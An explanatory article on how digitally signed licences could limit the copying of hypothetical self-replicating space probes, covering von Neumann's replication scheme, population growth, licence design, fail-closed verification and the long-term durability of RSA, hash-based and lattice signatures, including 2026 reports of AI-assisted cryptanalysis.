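# Cryptographically Signed Replication Licences for Self-Replicating Probes

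## Self-replicating probes and digital signatures

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. Nobody has built one. In the usual proposal, a civilization launches a few probes, each flies to a nearby star and mines asteroids or moons there, and the copies it builds go on to further stars. Under a replication licence, a probe would copy itself only after checking a message signed with a secret key by the civilization behind the first probes (the origin).

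The licence combines two ideas that developed separately. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann worked out how a machine can build a complete copy of itself. Digital signatures, which cryptographers devised in the 1970s, prove that the holder of a particular key approved a message, and they now protect software updates and web traffic.

### How a machine copies itself

People often call these craft von Neumann probes, but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever described one. They trace the idea in the scientific literature to a 1974 proposal by Michael Arbib, which already included the question "What if they start to mutate?"

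Von Neumann's own problem was logical. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the other plus rules for assembling it. By that reasoning, each generation should be simpler than its parent. Self-copying seems even harder, because a full description of the machine would have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

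Von Neumann, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, divides the work among three devices:

- The constructor A reads a coded description of any machine X and builds X from loose parts around it.
- The copier B takes a description and turns out two of them, whatever the description is about.
- The control C switches A and B on in the right order.

The combined machine A + B + C is then given a description of A + B + C. The control, C, has B duplicate the description and A build a new A + B + C from one copy. The other copy goes into the new machine, which then has everything its parent needed. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, singles out the double use of the description as the step that stops the regress: A interprets it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because B supplies it separately.

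A probe's stored description, its blueprint, would go through the same two steps. B copies without regard to content, which matters for safety because offspring inherit damaged lines as faithfully as sound ones. Von Neumann wanted this, because he hoped for machines that could inherit mutations and grow more capable. A probe designer would mostly want to prevent inherited mutations. But the same copying would also preserve a safety device. If the blueprint describes a verifier (the part that checks a licence and enables or blocks construction), every offspring gets one too, at least until a mutation removes it.

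Around 1980, Robert Freitas added the fuel, energy and repair that von Neumann had left out of his scheme, in what Freitas and Merkle describe as the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating probe. His probe carries a 443-ton "seed" with a doubling time of 53.7 years. The seed grows into a large factory that builds new probes, each weighing 107,000 tons before fuel and carrying a new seed.

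### How fast the numbers grow

Even slow copying adds up. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, uses the formula

P = (1 + r)^i

where r is the number of offspring each machine builds per generation, i is the number of generations and P is the population. Parents survive and go on building. With two offspring per generation the population triples each time, so 13 generations turn one machine into 3^13 = 1,594,323, or about 1.6 million. With one offspring per generation a population of that order takes 20 to 21 generations, and with three it takes a little over 10, so extra offspring soon stop buying much speed.

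Ellery gives 424 billion machines for the whole Galaxy after 24 generations, but the formula gives 3^24, about 282 billion. His larger number matches the running total 3^0 + 3^1 + … + 3^24, which counts surviving parents again in every generation. The discrepancy hardly matters at this scale, because both figures exceed the number of replications needed to explore the Galaxy, which Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimates at about 10^11, roughly one per star.

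The formula ignores distance. If each hop covers 10 light-years, no descendant is more than 240 light-years from home after 24 hops. A sphere of that radius holds only about 230,000 stars at the local density of 0.004 stars per cubic light-year given in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022). The same assumptions imply that the population outgrows the supply of fresh stars at around the ninth generation. From then on, the speed of the frontier limits growth, and the number of generations needed rises far above 24. A line of descent that crosses 50,000 light-years in 10-light-year hops is 5,000 generations long, though longer hops would reduce that number. Wiley collects estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for filling the Galaxy. A control on copying might therefore have to survive thousands of successive copyings, over a period longer than any institution has lasted.

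### The dispute over runaway probes

The debate over whether self-replicating probes would stay under control began as a debate about aliens. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilization would send such probes, because after the first few the rest come "with no further expense to the original species", as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes him. We see no probes, so he concluded that no such civilizations exist.

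Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a prudent civilization would never build self-replicating probes. In Wiley's account of their case, a mutation might remove the limit on a probe's reproduction or turn the probes against the homeworld, eventually producing a technological cancer that converts all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) cites their paper for a population of about 10^47 within 150 generations, after which the probes would start to consume each other. That works out to unrestricted growth by a factor of about 2.06 per generation. Distance would slow this growth, since 150 hops of 10 light-years reach only 1,500 light-years, but the probes would still be dangerous if nobody could stop them.

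Wiley has several replies, of unequal strength. The best one, which he credits partly to Tipler, concerns data. Evolution has no foresight, whereas engineers can build in checks. Computers rewrite every bit of their working memory many times a second and almost never let an error through unnoticed. A probe could test each new blueprint in a similar way and leave any mutant inert, and Wiley thinks that "a simple checksum might suffice". (A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. If the file changes by accident, the number almost certainly changes too.)

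He also compares probes with cells. A human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of replications needed to explore the Galaxy, and many people never develop cancer. He infers that the risk of a cancerous probe anywhere in the Galaxy should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even if probes replicate no more reliably than cells.

Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, call this comparison incorrect, because a single probe would probably contain complex software and a large number of components that each correspond to a cell. They seem right. Von Neumann guessed that a machine needs millions of elementary parts before it can build its equal. At one million parts per probe, 10^11 replications mean 10^17 parts copied, which is ten times the cell divisions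 in a human life if each part counts as one cell. This reverses Wiley's reassuring ratio. The new ratio does not show that dangerous mutations are likely, since nobody knows the error rate per part, but it does mean that the cell comparison offers no support and the case has to rest on the data argument. Nicholson and Forgan still agree with Wiley that the fear of mutation would not deter every civilization. Their simulation does not help settle the matter, because it assumes that every copy is perfect.

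Wiley's last reply is that a probe at least as intelligent as a human would notice if one of its offspring were seriously defective. Perhaps it would, but this assumes that the parent itself is not defective.

Even if the data argument succeeds and no blueprint ever changes, the population still triples every generation, because the blueprint includes the instruction to copy. Data integrity preserves the decision that the origin made at launch, but it gives nobody a way to decide later, star by star, whether copying should continue. A generation counter of the kind Ellery proposes does stop the growth, but the origin also fixes that limit in advance.

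A later decision has to be sent to the probe as a message, and a checksum cannot protect that message against fraud, because anyone who can write an order to replicate can also calculate its checksum. A correct checksum therefore shows that the order arrived intact, but not who sent it.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A digital signature ties a message to a secret. The signer first applies a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a number of fixed length called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces a hash of 256 bits. With a good hash function, changing one letter of the message changes the hash unpredictably, and nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given hash, or two messages with the same hash. Computing a hash requires no secret, so a hash alone has the same weakness as a checksum: anyone who alters the message can compute a new one to match.

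The secret comes from a pair of keys. A signature scheme has three procedures:

- Key generation produces a private key, which the signer keeps, and a matching public key, which anybody may have.
- Signing takes the private key and the hash of a message and produces a number, the signature.
- Verifying takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns "accept" or "reject".

A digital signature scheme counts as secure if an attacker who has the public key and has seen any number of genuine signatures still cannot, in practice, produce a valid signature for a new message.

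A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest schemes, shows the arithmetic with numbers far too small to protect anything. The origin picks the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get 33. Its public key is the pair (33, 3), and its private key is 7. To hash a message, the origin adds up the positions of its letters in the alphabet and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. COPY TWO adds up to 117, so its hash is 18.

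To sign, the origin raises 18 to the power 7 and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 6. It sends this number with the message COPY TWO. A probe that holds only the public key raises 6 to the power 3 to get 216, then divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 18. It hashes the message, also gets 18, and accepts. If someone changes the message to COPY TEN in transit, the hash becomes 32 but the signature still yields 18, so the probe rejects it.

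This toy example is easy to break. COPY ALL also has the hash 18, so the signature on the message permitting two copies is also valid for a message permitting any number. Real hash functions have to make such collisions practically impossible to find. The private key is also easy to work out. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then find the private key, 7, which leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by the public exponent, 3, and divided by 20. Real RSA keys commonly use a product of 617 decimal digits. Nobody has published a practical way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer, but nobody has proved that it can't be done.

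### Certificates, and the key that every probe can carry

If the origin had to sign every licence itself, distant probes would wait decades or centuries for an answer. The origin can instead sign a certificate, which is a statement about someone else's key, for instance that the holder of public key K may license copying around certain stars. The private key that matches K, called the delegate key, could then be kept at a station near those stars.

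A probe near the station receives a licence and the certificate together. It already holds the public key that matches the root key, which is the origin's own private key. It uses that public key to verify the certificate, which establishes that K is genuine and specifies what K may authorize. Then it checks the licence with K. If the certificate allows the station to appoint further signers, each one adds a signature for the probe to check, but every chain must lead back to the public key that the probe carried from the start. Web browsers verify the identity of sites in much the same way, using a list of root certificates supplied with the browser or the operating system.

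Digital signatures suit self-replicating probes because one key signs licences and a different key checks them. If the origin and its probes shared a password instead, every probe that could check a licence would have to contain the password, and could use it to write licences for itself and its neighbours. After 24 generations under Ellery's formula, 282 billion probes would hold the password, and an intruder would need to open only one of them to learn it.

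With a key pair, the blueprint contains the public key and nothing that needs to be kept secret, unlike in proposals to encrypt a replicator's instructions. Von Neumann's copier duplicates the public key into each offspring along with everything else. A probe, or anyone who captures it, can use this key to check licences but not to write them. The public key does need protection against change. If someone replaces it with their own in a single probe, that probe and all its descendants will accept that person's licences as valid.

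## What a replication licence authorizes and how a probe checks it

A replication licence is a signed message that permits one named probe to build a fixed number of copies of itself, from one exact blueprint, at one place and within a set period.

No published paper seems to specify a complete scheme of this kind. The version below combines ideas from work on replicator safety, cryptography, spacecraft reliability and long-term governance. Results marked as arithmetic do not come from those sources and depend on the assumptions given with them.

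### What the licence contains

The closest engineering proposal is for computer chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes "offline licensing", in which an AI chip works only within an allowance that a regulator has signed. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity, the number of clock cycles the chip may run and a licence ID, which lets the chip detect a licence it has already used. The chip records its usage and halts when the allowance runs out.

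A probe needs a longer licence, because its product is another machine that can copy itself. A licence for Probe 7, a hypothetical probe at a star 10 light-years from the origin, might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The origin's root key | Tells the verifier which public key to use |
| Parent identity | Probe 7 | Stops other probes from using the licence |
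| Child identities | Probes 7-1 and 7-2 | Gives each permitted copy its own name |
| Blueprint hash | A 256-bit number | Ties the licence to one exact design |
| Place | The star where Probe 7 is | Stops Probe 7 from using the licence elsewhere |
| Validity dates | Mission years 400 to 500 | Limits how long an old decision stays in force |
| Number of copies | 2 | Sets the limit |
| Signature | A number computed from all the other fields | Shows that the issuer approved exactly this licence |

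A probe's identity has to be stored in a memory separate from its blueprint, and the parent writes it there from the licence when it builds the child. If the identity were part of the blueprint, each child of Probe 7 would also be Probe 7 and could use Probe 7's licences. The child identities also serve the same purpose as the chip's licence ID, because a verifier that has already recorded the building of Probe 7-1 can refuse to build it again.

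The blueprint hash protects the licensing system as well as the rest of the design. If someone removes the verifier from the blueprint or replaces the public key, the hash no longer matches the one the origin signed.

The dates in a licence should limit when construction may begin, not when it ends, because construction may be very slow. In Freitas's design, the seed would take about 425 years to grow to the mass of a finished probe (calculated by assuming steady doubling and ignoring the extra mass of the factory). If the 100-year window in the example applied to the end of construction, no probe of this kind could use the licence.

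### One act of copying, step by step

Suppose that the verifier is a separate unit controlling power to the constructor, and that the power is off by default. Freitas and Merkle cite a homely precedent in the rules of BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting contest. Those rules require every autonomous function to start out disabled until a specific remote command turns it on. For Probe 7, the sequence might run as follows:

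1. The receiver corrects transmission errors. The spacecraft standard that Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, cite for commands adds 7 check bits to every 56 bits of data. If the message is too badly damaged to repair, the probe requests another, which takes at least 20 years to arrive.
2. The verifier checks the signature with the issuer's public key. If the issuer is a delegate, it first checks the certificates that lead back to the root key. On failure, it discards the message and records the attempt.
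3. It compares the parent identity in the licence with its own. If they differ, the licence is for another probe and has no effect here.
4. It compares the place and dates with the probe's navigation data and clocks. It stores a licence that is not yet valid and discards one that has expired. If the probe cannot establish where it is or what year it is, the power stays off.
5. It computes the hash of the stored blueprint. On a mismatch, the probe tries its backup copies (Ellery and Eiben suggest keeping five, after the Space Shuttle's five computers). If none of them matches, construction cannot begin.
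6. It compares the child identities with its record of copies already begun. If none is left, it stops. Otherwise it marks one as used.
7. It turns on the constructor for that child.

The order of the last two steps matters. If the power fails after the verifier has marked a child as used but before construction starts, the probe loses one permitted copy. In the reverse order, the same fault would give it an extra one. Ellery's proposed generation counter follows the safer order, because the machine physically removes a memory cell before it copies anything. (A probe might still use a licence twice if someone restored an old version of its records.)

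The chip design has a shorter sequence. The chip first runs "secure boot", a start-up routine that confirms the chip's software is genuine. It then checks that the licence is authentic and unused, and adds the new allowance to a usage meter. A probe's verifier would also need something like secure boot, since altered checking software could approve anything.

Deciding what counts as copying is a harder problem. The constructor also makes spare parts for its own probe. If the verifier blocks all construction, an unlicensed probe can't repair itself, but allowing repairs could let the probe make a complete set of spare parts and assemble them into a child.

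One way to limit replication is to control a single indispensable step. Sitaker (2016), in a short personal note titled *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, suggests that a person could carry out the last step of each robot's assembly, for example by installing a fuse. In a probe, the verifier could instead withhold power from each child until it confirms that the licence is valid. But Sitaker also points out that extracting raw material is the step most likely to damage the surroundings. A check only at the end would let a probe mine an asteroid and stockpile fully built children without a valid licence.

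Checking both before construction and before activation is probably better. The verifier would block mining and manufacture beyond a repair allowance until it had accepted a licence. Before activating the child, it would hash the blueprint in the child's memory and confirm the child's identity. The second check is useful even if the first passes, because an intact blueprint could change during a 425-year build.

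### Four safeguards that resemble a licence

Suppose Probe 7 has built both permitted children. Its blueprint is undamaged and it has plenty of ore, but a fault in its planning software causes it to start building a third. A working verifier stops the attempt at step 6 because no unused child identity remains. Several other safeguards can resemble a licence but handle this case differently.

A signed blueprint does not stop a probe from building a third child. The signature shows that the origin approved the design, and every copy has the same design, so the check succeeds however many copies the probe has made. Wiley's checksum has the same limitation. Ellery and Eiben recommend error-correcting codes to prevent mutations and consider an error rate of one bit in 10^15 desirable, but even an error rate of zero would not limit the number of copies.

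Encrypting the blueprint is an older idea. In February 1999, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, co-sponsored a workshop in Monterey, California, on developing molecular machines safely. The participants included Eric Drexler, who had popularized the idea of molecular manufacturing, and Ralph Merkle. The guidelines that followed recommend that a self-replicating device encrypt its blueprint "such that any replication error will randomize" it. With a suitable cipher, one wrong bit in the stored blueprint turns the decoded version into noise, so a mutant cannot build anything. The guidelines also recommend encrypting instruction sets, to discourage piracy and irresponsible proliferation, and having replicators keep audit trails.

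Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, found encryption the most interesting part of the guidelines, as a safeguard against hijacking. It might hinder someone who captured a probe and tried to change its design. But it does not stop Probe 7 from building a third child, because whatever enabled the probe to decrypt its blueprint for the first two will work again. The origin could send a fresh decryption key for each copy as a kind of permission, but a probe that kept the decrypted blueprint would never need another key.

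Broadcast control does prevent the third child. Freitas and Merkle describe a "broadcast architecture", in which the constructor holds no blueprint and a central computer sends it each instruction during construction. A 1980 NASA study had already considered running a lunar factory this way from Earth. Merkle developed the idea for molecular machines, and by the end of 1992 he had simplified his constructors to what he called ["gutless wonders"](#), which could barely interpret an order to move an arm.

 

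Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech Part 3* extends the idea to replicators in space, with scientists on Earth keeping the "genetic" information and broadcasting it.

Under this system, Probe 7 needs another full transmission before it can build a third child, so it won't build one if the operators send nothing. The drawback is that a constructor 10 light-years away that meets an unexpected kind of rock has to wait 20 years for new instructions. A broadcast also drives every constructor within range, so unless the instructions carried an address, those meant for Probe 8 could set Probe 7 to work too. The broadcast also doesn't prove who sent it. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) proposes encrypting the instructions, which would help, but any machine with enough memory to record the decrypted instructions could replay them later.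 A licence is a much shorter message, because the probe already has the blueprint and needs only permission to use it.

Withholding a material can also stop the third child, and does not depend on software. Ellery and Eiben designed two such "kill switches" for self-replicating machines on the Moon:

- Earth supplies salt, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without it, the machines cannot make certain magnets, silicone plastics and oils, or several other necessities.
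- A central depot at the lunar south pole supplies tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid ore. Without these, the machines cannot make motors, tool steel or the cathodes in their vacuum-tube electronics.

If Probe 7 has received enough salt for two children, a software fault can't give it enough for a third. But salt works equally well for any probe and any blueprint, so a thief could use it, and a probe that used less salt per child might build more children than intended. Ellery and Eiben also warn that central depots become traffic bottlenecks as the population grows.

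The larger problem is that the method depends on local scarcity. Ellery and Eiben concede that withholding salt would not work even on Mars, and Ellery later wrote that, of their 2019 safeguards, only the error-correcting codes would suit an interstellar probe. The origin could instead withhold an artificial component that no probe can make, which the Foresight guidelines call a "vitamin". If the origin supplied one gram for each of the 10^11 copies needed to explore the Galaxy, it would have to send 100,000 tonnes, nearly the mass of one of Freitas's probes. Delivery would also be slow, since a shipment travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years to cover 10 light-years, whereas a licence takes 10.

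None of these proposals includes a signature for each copy. The Foresight guidelines would rule out a licensed probe, since one of their principles is that artificial replicators must not be capable of replicating in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device with both the machinery to copy itself and the instructions to direct that machinery. Broadcast control removes the instructions from the device, but a licensed probe keeps both, so its safety depends on the licence check. Jacobstein acknowledges that a sophisticated and determined adversary can circumvent most embedded controls.

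### When the check cannot be completed

Some probe will eventually be unable to finish the sequence, for example because its receiver breaks, its clocks disagree, or the origin stops sending licences. In all these cases, a verifier that fails closed blocks copying, while one that fails open allows it.

Engineers usually design dangerous machines to fail closed. BattleBots must cut power to their wheels and weapons within one second of losing the remote-control signal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes proposals in which a chip with an expired licence shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains a new one.

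For probes, failing closed can end the whole expansion. In his 2025 paper on technosignatures, Ellery gives the condition for survival: expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. Suppose that each probe tries to build two children in its lifetime and that 80% of finished children reach another star in working order. If a fraction a of the attempts receive a licence and pass the check, each probe leaves on average

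2 × 0.8 × a = 1.6a

working successors. The population keeps growing only if a is greater than 0.625. At a = 0.6, each generation is 96% the size of the one before, and 1,000 probes dwindle to about 17 after 100 generations. (This is arithmetic, assuming that the rates never change and that each parent eventually wears out.)

Scattered failures are therefore tolerable up to a point, but shared ones are much worse. Every probe has the same verifier design and depends on the same root key. If the origin stops transmitting, or a design flaw makes verifiers reject genuine licences, a can drop to zero everywhere. The existing probes could still explore and send back data but would have no successors.

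Failing open avoids this outcome, but it lets a probe with a broken receiver copy itself without restriction. Any offspring that inherited the defect could do the same. An intruder could also jam the receiver instead of forging a licence. Ellery and Eiben argue that partial control is worse than none because it gives an illusion of control. They were writing about attempts to steer how machines learn and evolve, but their argument applies at least as well to a licence check that fails open.

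Failing closed looks like the better default, mainly because the civilization that launched the probes can recover from it. If that civilization still exists, it can launch new probes with a corrected verifier and has to build only the first generation itself, but it can't recall a runaway population. The argument is weaker if the civilization has died out. Wiley lists the ability to continue a mission after the makers are gone as one of the attractions of self-replicating probes, and a fail-closed licence gives up that advantage unless someone nearer the probes can also sign.

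A compromise could be modelled on the chip that runs at reduced capacity. After, say, 1,000 years of silence, a probe could build a single replacement and then permanently disable its own constructor, so the population would not grow during the silence. If 80% of the replacements worked and no licences arrived, about 11% of the original number would remain after ten generations (0.8^10), which gives the origin perhaps 10,000 years to restore contact. This depends on each parent disabling its constructor. If that step failed in every generation and all the offspring survived, the population would double each time, and one probe would become 8,192 after 13 generations.

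## How long a signature scheme stays unforgeable

Everything else in a replication licence depends on the signature, because anyone who can forge it can fill in any parent's name, dates and number of copies. Probes may still be checking licences thousands of years after launch, while the oldest digital signature schemes are about fifty years old.

### What "unforgeable" assumes

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest gave the standard definition of unforgeability in the 1980s. The attacker has the public key and can choose messages for the signer to sign. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

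A signature scheme is unforgeable only against attackers with limited computing power. Anyone with the public key can run the verifying procedure in private, so an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one passed. Cryptographers express the difficulty of forgery in bits. At 128-bit security, the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps, though someone may later find a faster one.

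Signatures need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Key generation must be one, because it turns secret random numbers into a public key, and anyone who could reverse it could sign. In 1990 John Rompel proved the converse, that a secure signature scheme can be built from any one-way function. Secure signatures therefore exist if and only if one-way functions do, and nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer is yes, every scheme with a public verifying key is breakable in principle.

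Beliefs of this kind can change suddenly. Computer scientists had long accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve the logic puzzle 3-SAT grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI said that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the company had checked the proof with verification software, and outside experts, including two of the hypothesis's originators, were to review it. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that a refutation would lead to methods that take less than exponential time for a wide class of problems.

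One-way functions could survive this, because the new method is still too slow to show that P equals NP. Reversing SHA-256 can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but one with tens of thousands of variables, so even a much better solver might take longer than plain guessing.

### Why RSA and elliptic curves will not last

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast way to factor on a quantum computer, and the toy RSA key from earlier, 33, is large enough to show how. Take successive powers of 5 and keep the remainder after dividing by 33:

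5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, and then 5 again.

The sequence repeats every ten steps. Halfway through the cycle stands 23, and 23 × 23 leaves a remainder of 1. That makes (23 − 1) × (23 + 1) a multiple of 33. The attacker takes the largest factor that 22 shares with 33, which is 11, and the largest that 24 shares with it, which is 3. These are the secret primes. (Some starting numbers fail, in which case the attacker picks another.)

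For a 617-digit key, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can run the calculation on a superposition of all the exponents at once and combine the results so that those that do not fit the cycle cancel out. A variant of the same method breaks elliptic-curve signatures, the other common type. Their private key is the number of times the signer adds a point on a curve to itself, and these additions also produce a repeating pattern.

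Nobody has a quantum computer large enough to break 2048-bit RSA yet, but estimates of the necessary size have dropped quickly. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the best non-quantum attack at about 2^112 operations. It also lists an estimate that a quantum computer would need 20 million physical qubits (its hardware units) and eight hours. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) lowers the number to 22,593 by using a special kind of qubit, though the attack would take 3.14 days.

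Some of the reductions in qubit count come from assuming hardware that is harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that another design would need fewer than 100,000 qubits but much more complicated wiring between them. For 256-bit elliptic curves, *Quantum Horizon* (2026) cites an estimate of fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. It puts the largest machines of 2026 at roughly 1,000 to 1,200.

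It would be reckless to assume that nobody will close the gap during a probe's first century of flight, let alone in 5,000 generations. Longer RSA keys offer little protection, because the work of a quantum attack grows only with about the cube of the key length, so doubling the key length requires about eight times the computation.

### Signatures made from hashes

A signature scheme can do without factoring and curves altogether. Leslie Lamport's scheme, published in 1979, needs only a hash function:

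1. The signer generates 256 pairs of secret random numbers, one pair for each bit of a message's hash.
2. The signer hashes all 512 numbers and publishes the results as the public key.
3. To sign a message, the signer hashes it and goes through the bits. For a 0, the signer reveals the first number of the pair, and for a 1, the second.
4. The verifier hashes the revealed numbers and compares them with the public key.

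To sign a different message, a forger would need numbers that the signer kept secret, and getting them from the public key would mean reversing the hash function.

Each key is safe for only one message. After five signatures, the signer has revealed both numbers in all but about 16 of the 256 pairs. A forger then has to find a message whose hash happens to match in those 16 places, which takes about 2^16, or 65,000, attempts. (This is arithmetic, treating the hashes as random.)

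Ralph Merkle found a way to combine many one-time public keys into one. The signer hashes each one-time key, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains at the top of the tree. That hash is the only public key the verifier has to store. Each signature includes one neighbouring hash from each level so that the verifier can recompute the path to the top.

A tree with 37 levels contains 2^37, or about 137 billion, one-time keys. That is enough to sign a separate licence for each of the 10^11 replications needed to explore the Galaxy. With 256-bit hashes, the path adds only 37 × 32 = 1,184 bytes to each licence.

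The signer must never use the same one-time key twice, so it must keep reliable records of which keys it has used. SP 800-208, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers schemes of this type. Another NIST standard, SLH-DSA, doesn't need these records because it chooses at random from an enormous number of keys, each of which can safely sign a few messages. Its signatures are roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, a size that is awkward for a web page but matters little for a licence that spends ten years in transit.

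Hash-based signatures make the weakest assumption of any practical scheme. They need a secure hash function, and one must exist if secure signatures are possible at all. The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Peter Scholze has warned that AI endangers all public-key cryptography, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*. That includes hash-based signatures, but they would probably be the last to be broken, because a hash function has no neat algebraic structure to exploit.

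### Signatures made from lattices

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. The signer keeps secret a set of short steps that generate the grid and publishes a set of long, skewed steps that generate the same grid. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a target location and uses the short steps to find a grid point nearby. The verifier checks that the point is on the grid and close to the target. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a point using only the long steps. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* describes FN-DSA, a scheme that NIST is standardizing, this way. NIST's finished lattice standard, ML-DSA, works differently but relies on a related problem.

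The theory behind lattices is unusually good. *Quantum Algorithms for Variants of Average-Case Lattice Problems* cites a proof that, for one basic problem, solving random cases is as hard as finding fairly short steps in every lattice. A forger who could break typical keys could therefore solve the worst cases. But nobody has proved that the worst cases are hard. Both schemes also use lattices with extra algebraic structure to make keys smaller.

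On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with its Claude models, that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by independent cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed.

A simplified example shows why the formula worried people. If we ignore constants, two attacks might each take 2^64 steps at n = 256. At n = 1,024, an attack whose running time grows exponentially would take 2^256 steps, while one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps would need only 2^100. However, the constants in the real algorithm are huge. According to CIRG, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations at the smallest ML-DSA size. The number of operations also rises exponentially with a power of the number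 of blocks, as the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson points out in a passage quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

So the attack does not threaten ML-DSA today. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises ML-DSA users to do nothing for now. A probe's designer should worry more, because they have to allow for thousands of years of improvements to the attack, and CIRG expects some soon.

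Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence in favour of using them. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) says he had asked years earlier why the designers didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure. Web browsers have a reason to keep keys small because they set up many connections a minute, but a probe that receives one licence a century can use larger keys.

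### How schemes have failed

Most signature schemes that failed did so within a few decades:

| Scheme | Published | Practical break | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5, a hash function | 1992 | 2004 (two files with one hash); 2008 (forged certificate) | About 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for the certificate |
| SHA-1, a hash function | 1995 | 2017 (two files with one hash) | About 6,500 processor-years and 110 graphics-processor-years |
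| Rainbow, a signature scheme | 2005 | 2022 (private key recovered) | 53 hours on a laptop, on average |
| HAWK-256, a test-sized signature scheme | 2022 | 2026 (equivalent private key recovered) | About 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server |

Flame, spyware that researchers discovered in 2012, exploited MD5's weakness to pass itself off as a Windows update. Its makers had constructed a certificate with the same MD5 hash as one that a Microsoft licensing service had signed. The signature was therefore valid for both certificates, and Flame's makers didn't need Microsoft's private key. The service was still using MD5, which had been unsafe for eight years by then.

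Rainbow was a finalist in NIST's competition for signatures that resist quantum computers, and its designers had mainly worried about attacks from those machines. After experts had studied the scheme for 17 years, Ward Beullens broke its smallest proposed version with an ordinary laptop.

HAWK was one of the nine additional signature candidates that NIST (2026) moved to a third round in May 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK found largely by an AI model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, after human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years.

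The attack on HAWK is easy to check because the released code recovers a working key and signs a message with it. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the attack cuts the work for HAWK-256 from 2^64 to 2^38 steps. The estimate for the smallest full-sized version falls from 2^150 to 2^108 steps, which is still too many to carry out. HAWK's developer then withdrew the scheme from the competition, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*.

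A signature scheme can also fail while its underlying problem stays hard. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), AI agents at Google DeepMind improved the best forgery attack on 1024-bit RSA by a factor of 1,600 in November 2026. The attack works when the forger controls at least about half of the signed block, and it takes less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find faults in eight published cryptographic constructions. Each fault lay in how the designers had used the hard problem.

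The table lists only failures, so it exaggerates how often schemes fail. RSA has survived attacks by ordinary computers since 1977, though with ever longer keys, and Lamport's idea has lasted almost as long. The public record may also leave out recent attacks. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said he had been briefed but could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

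### Guessing with the power of a star

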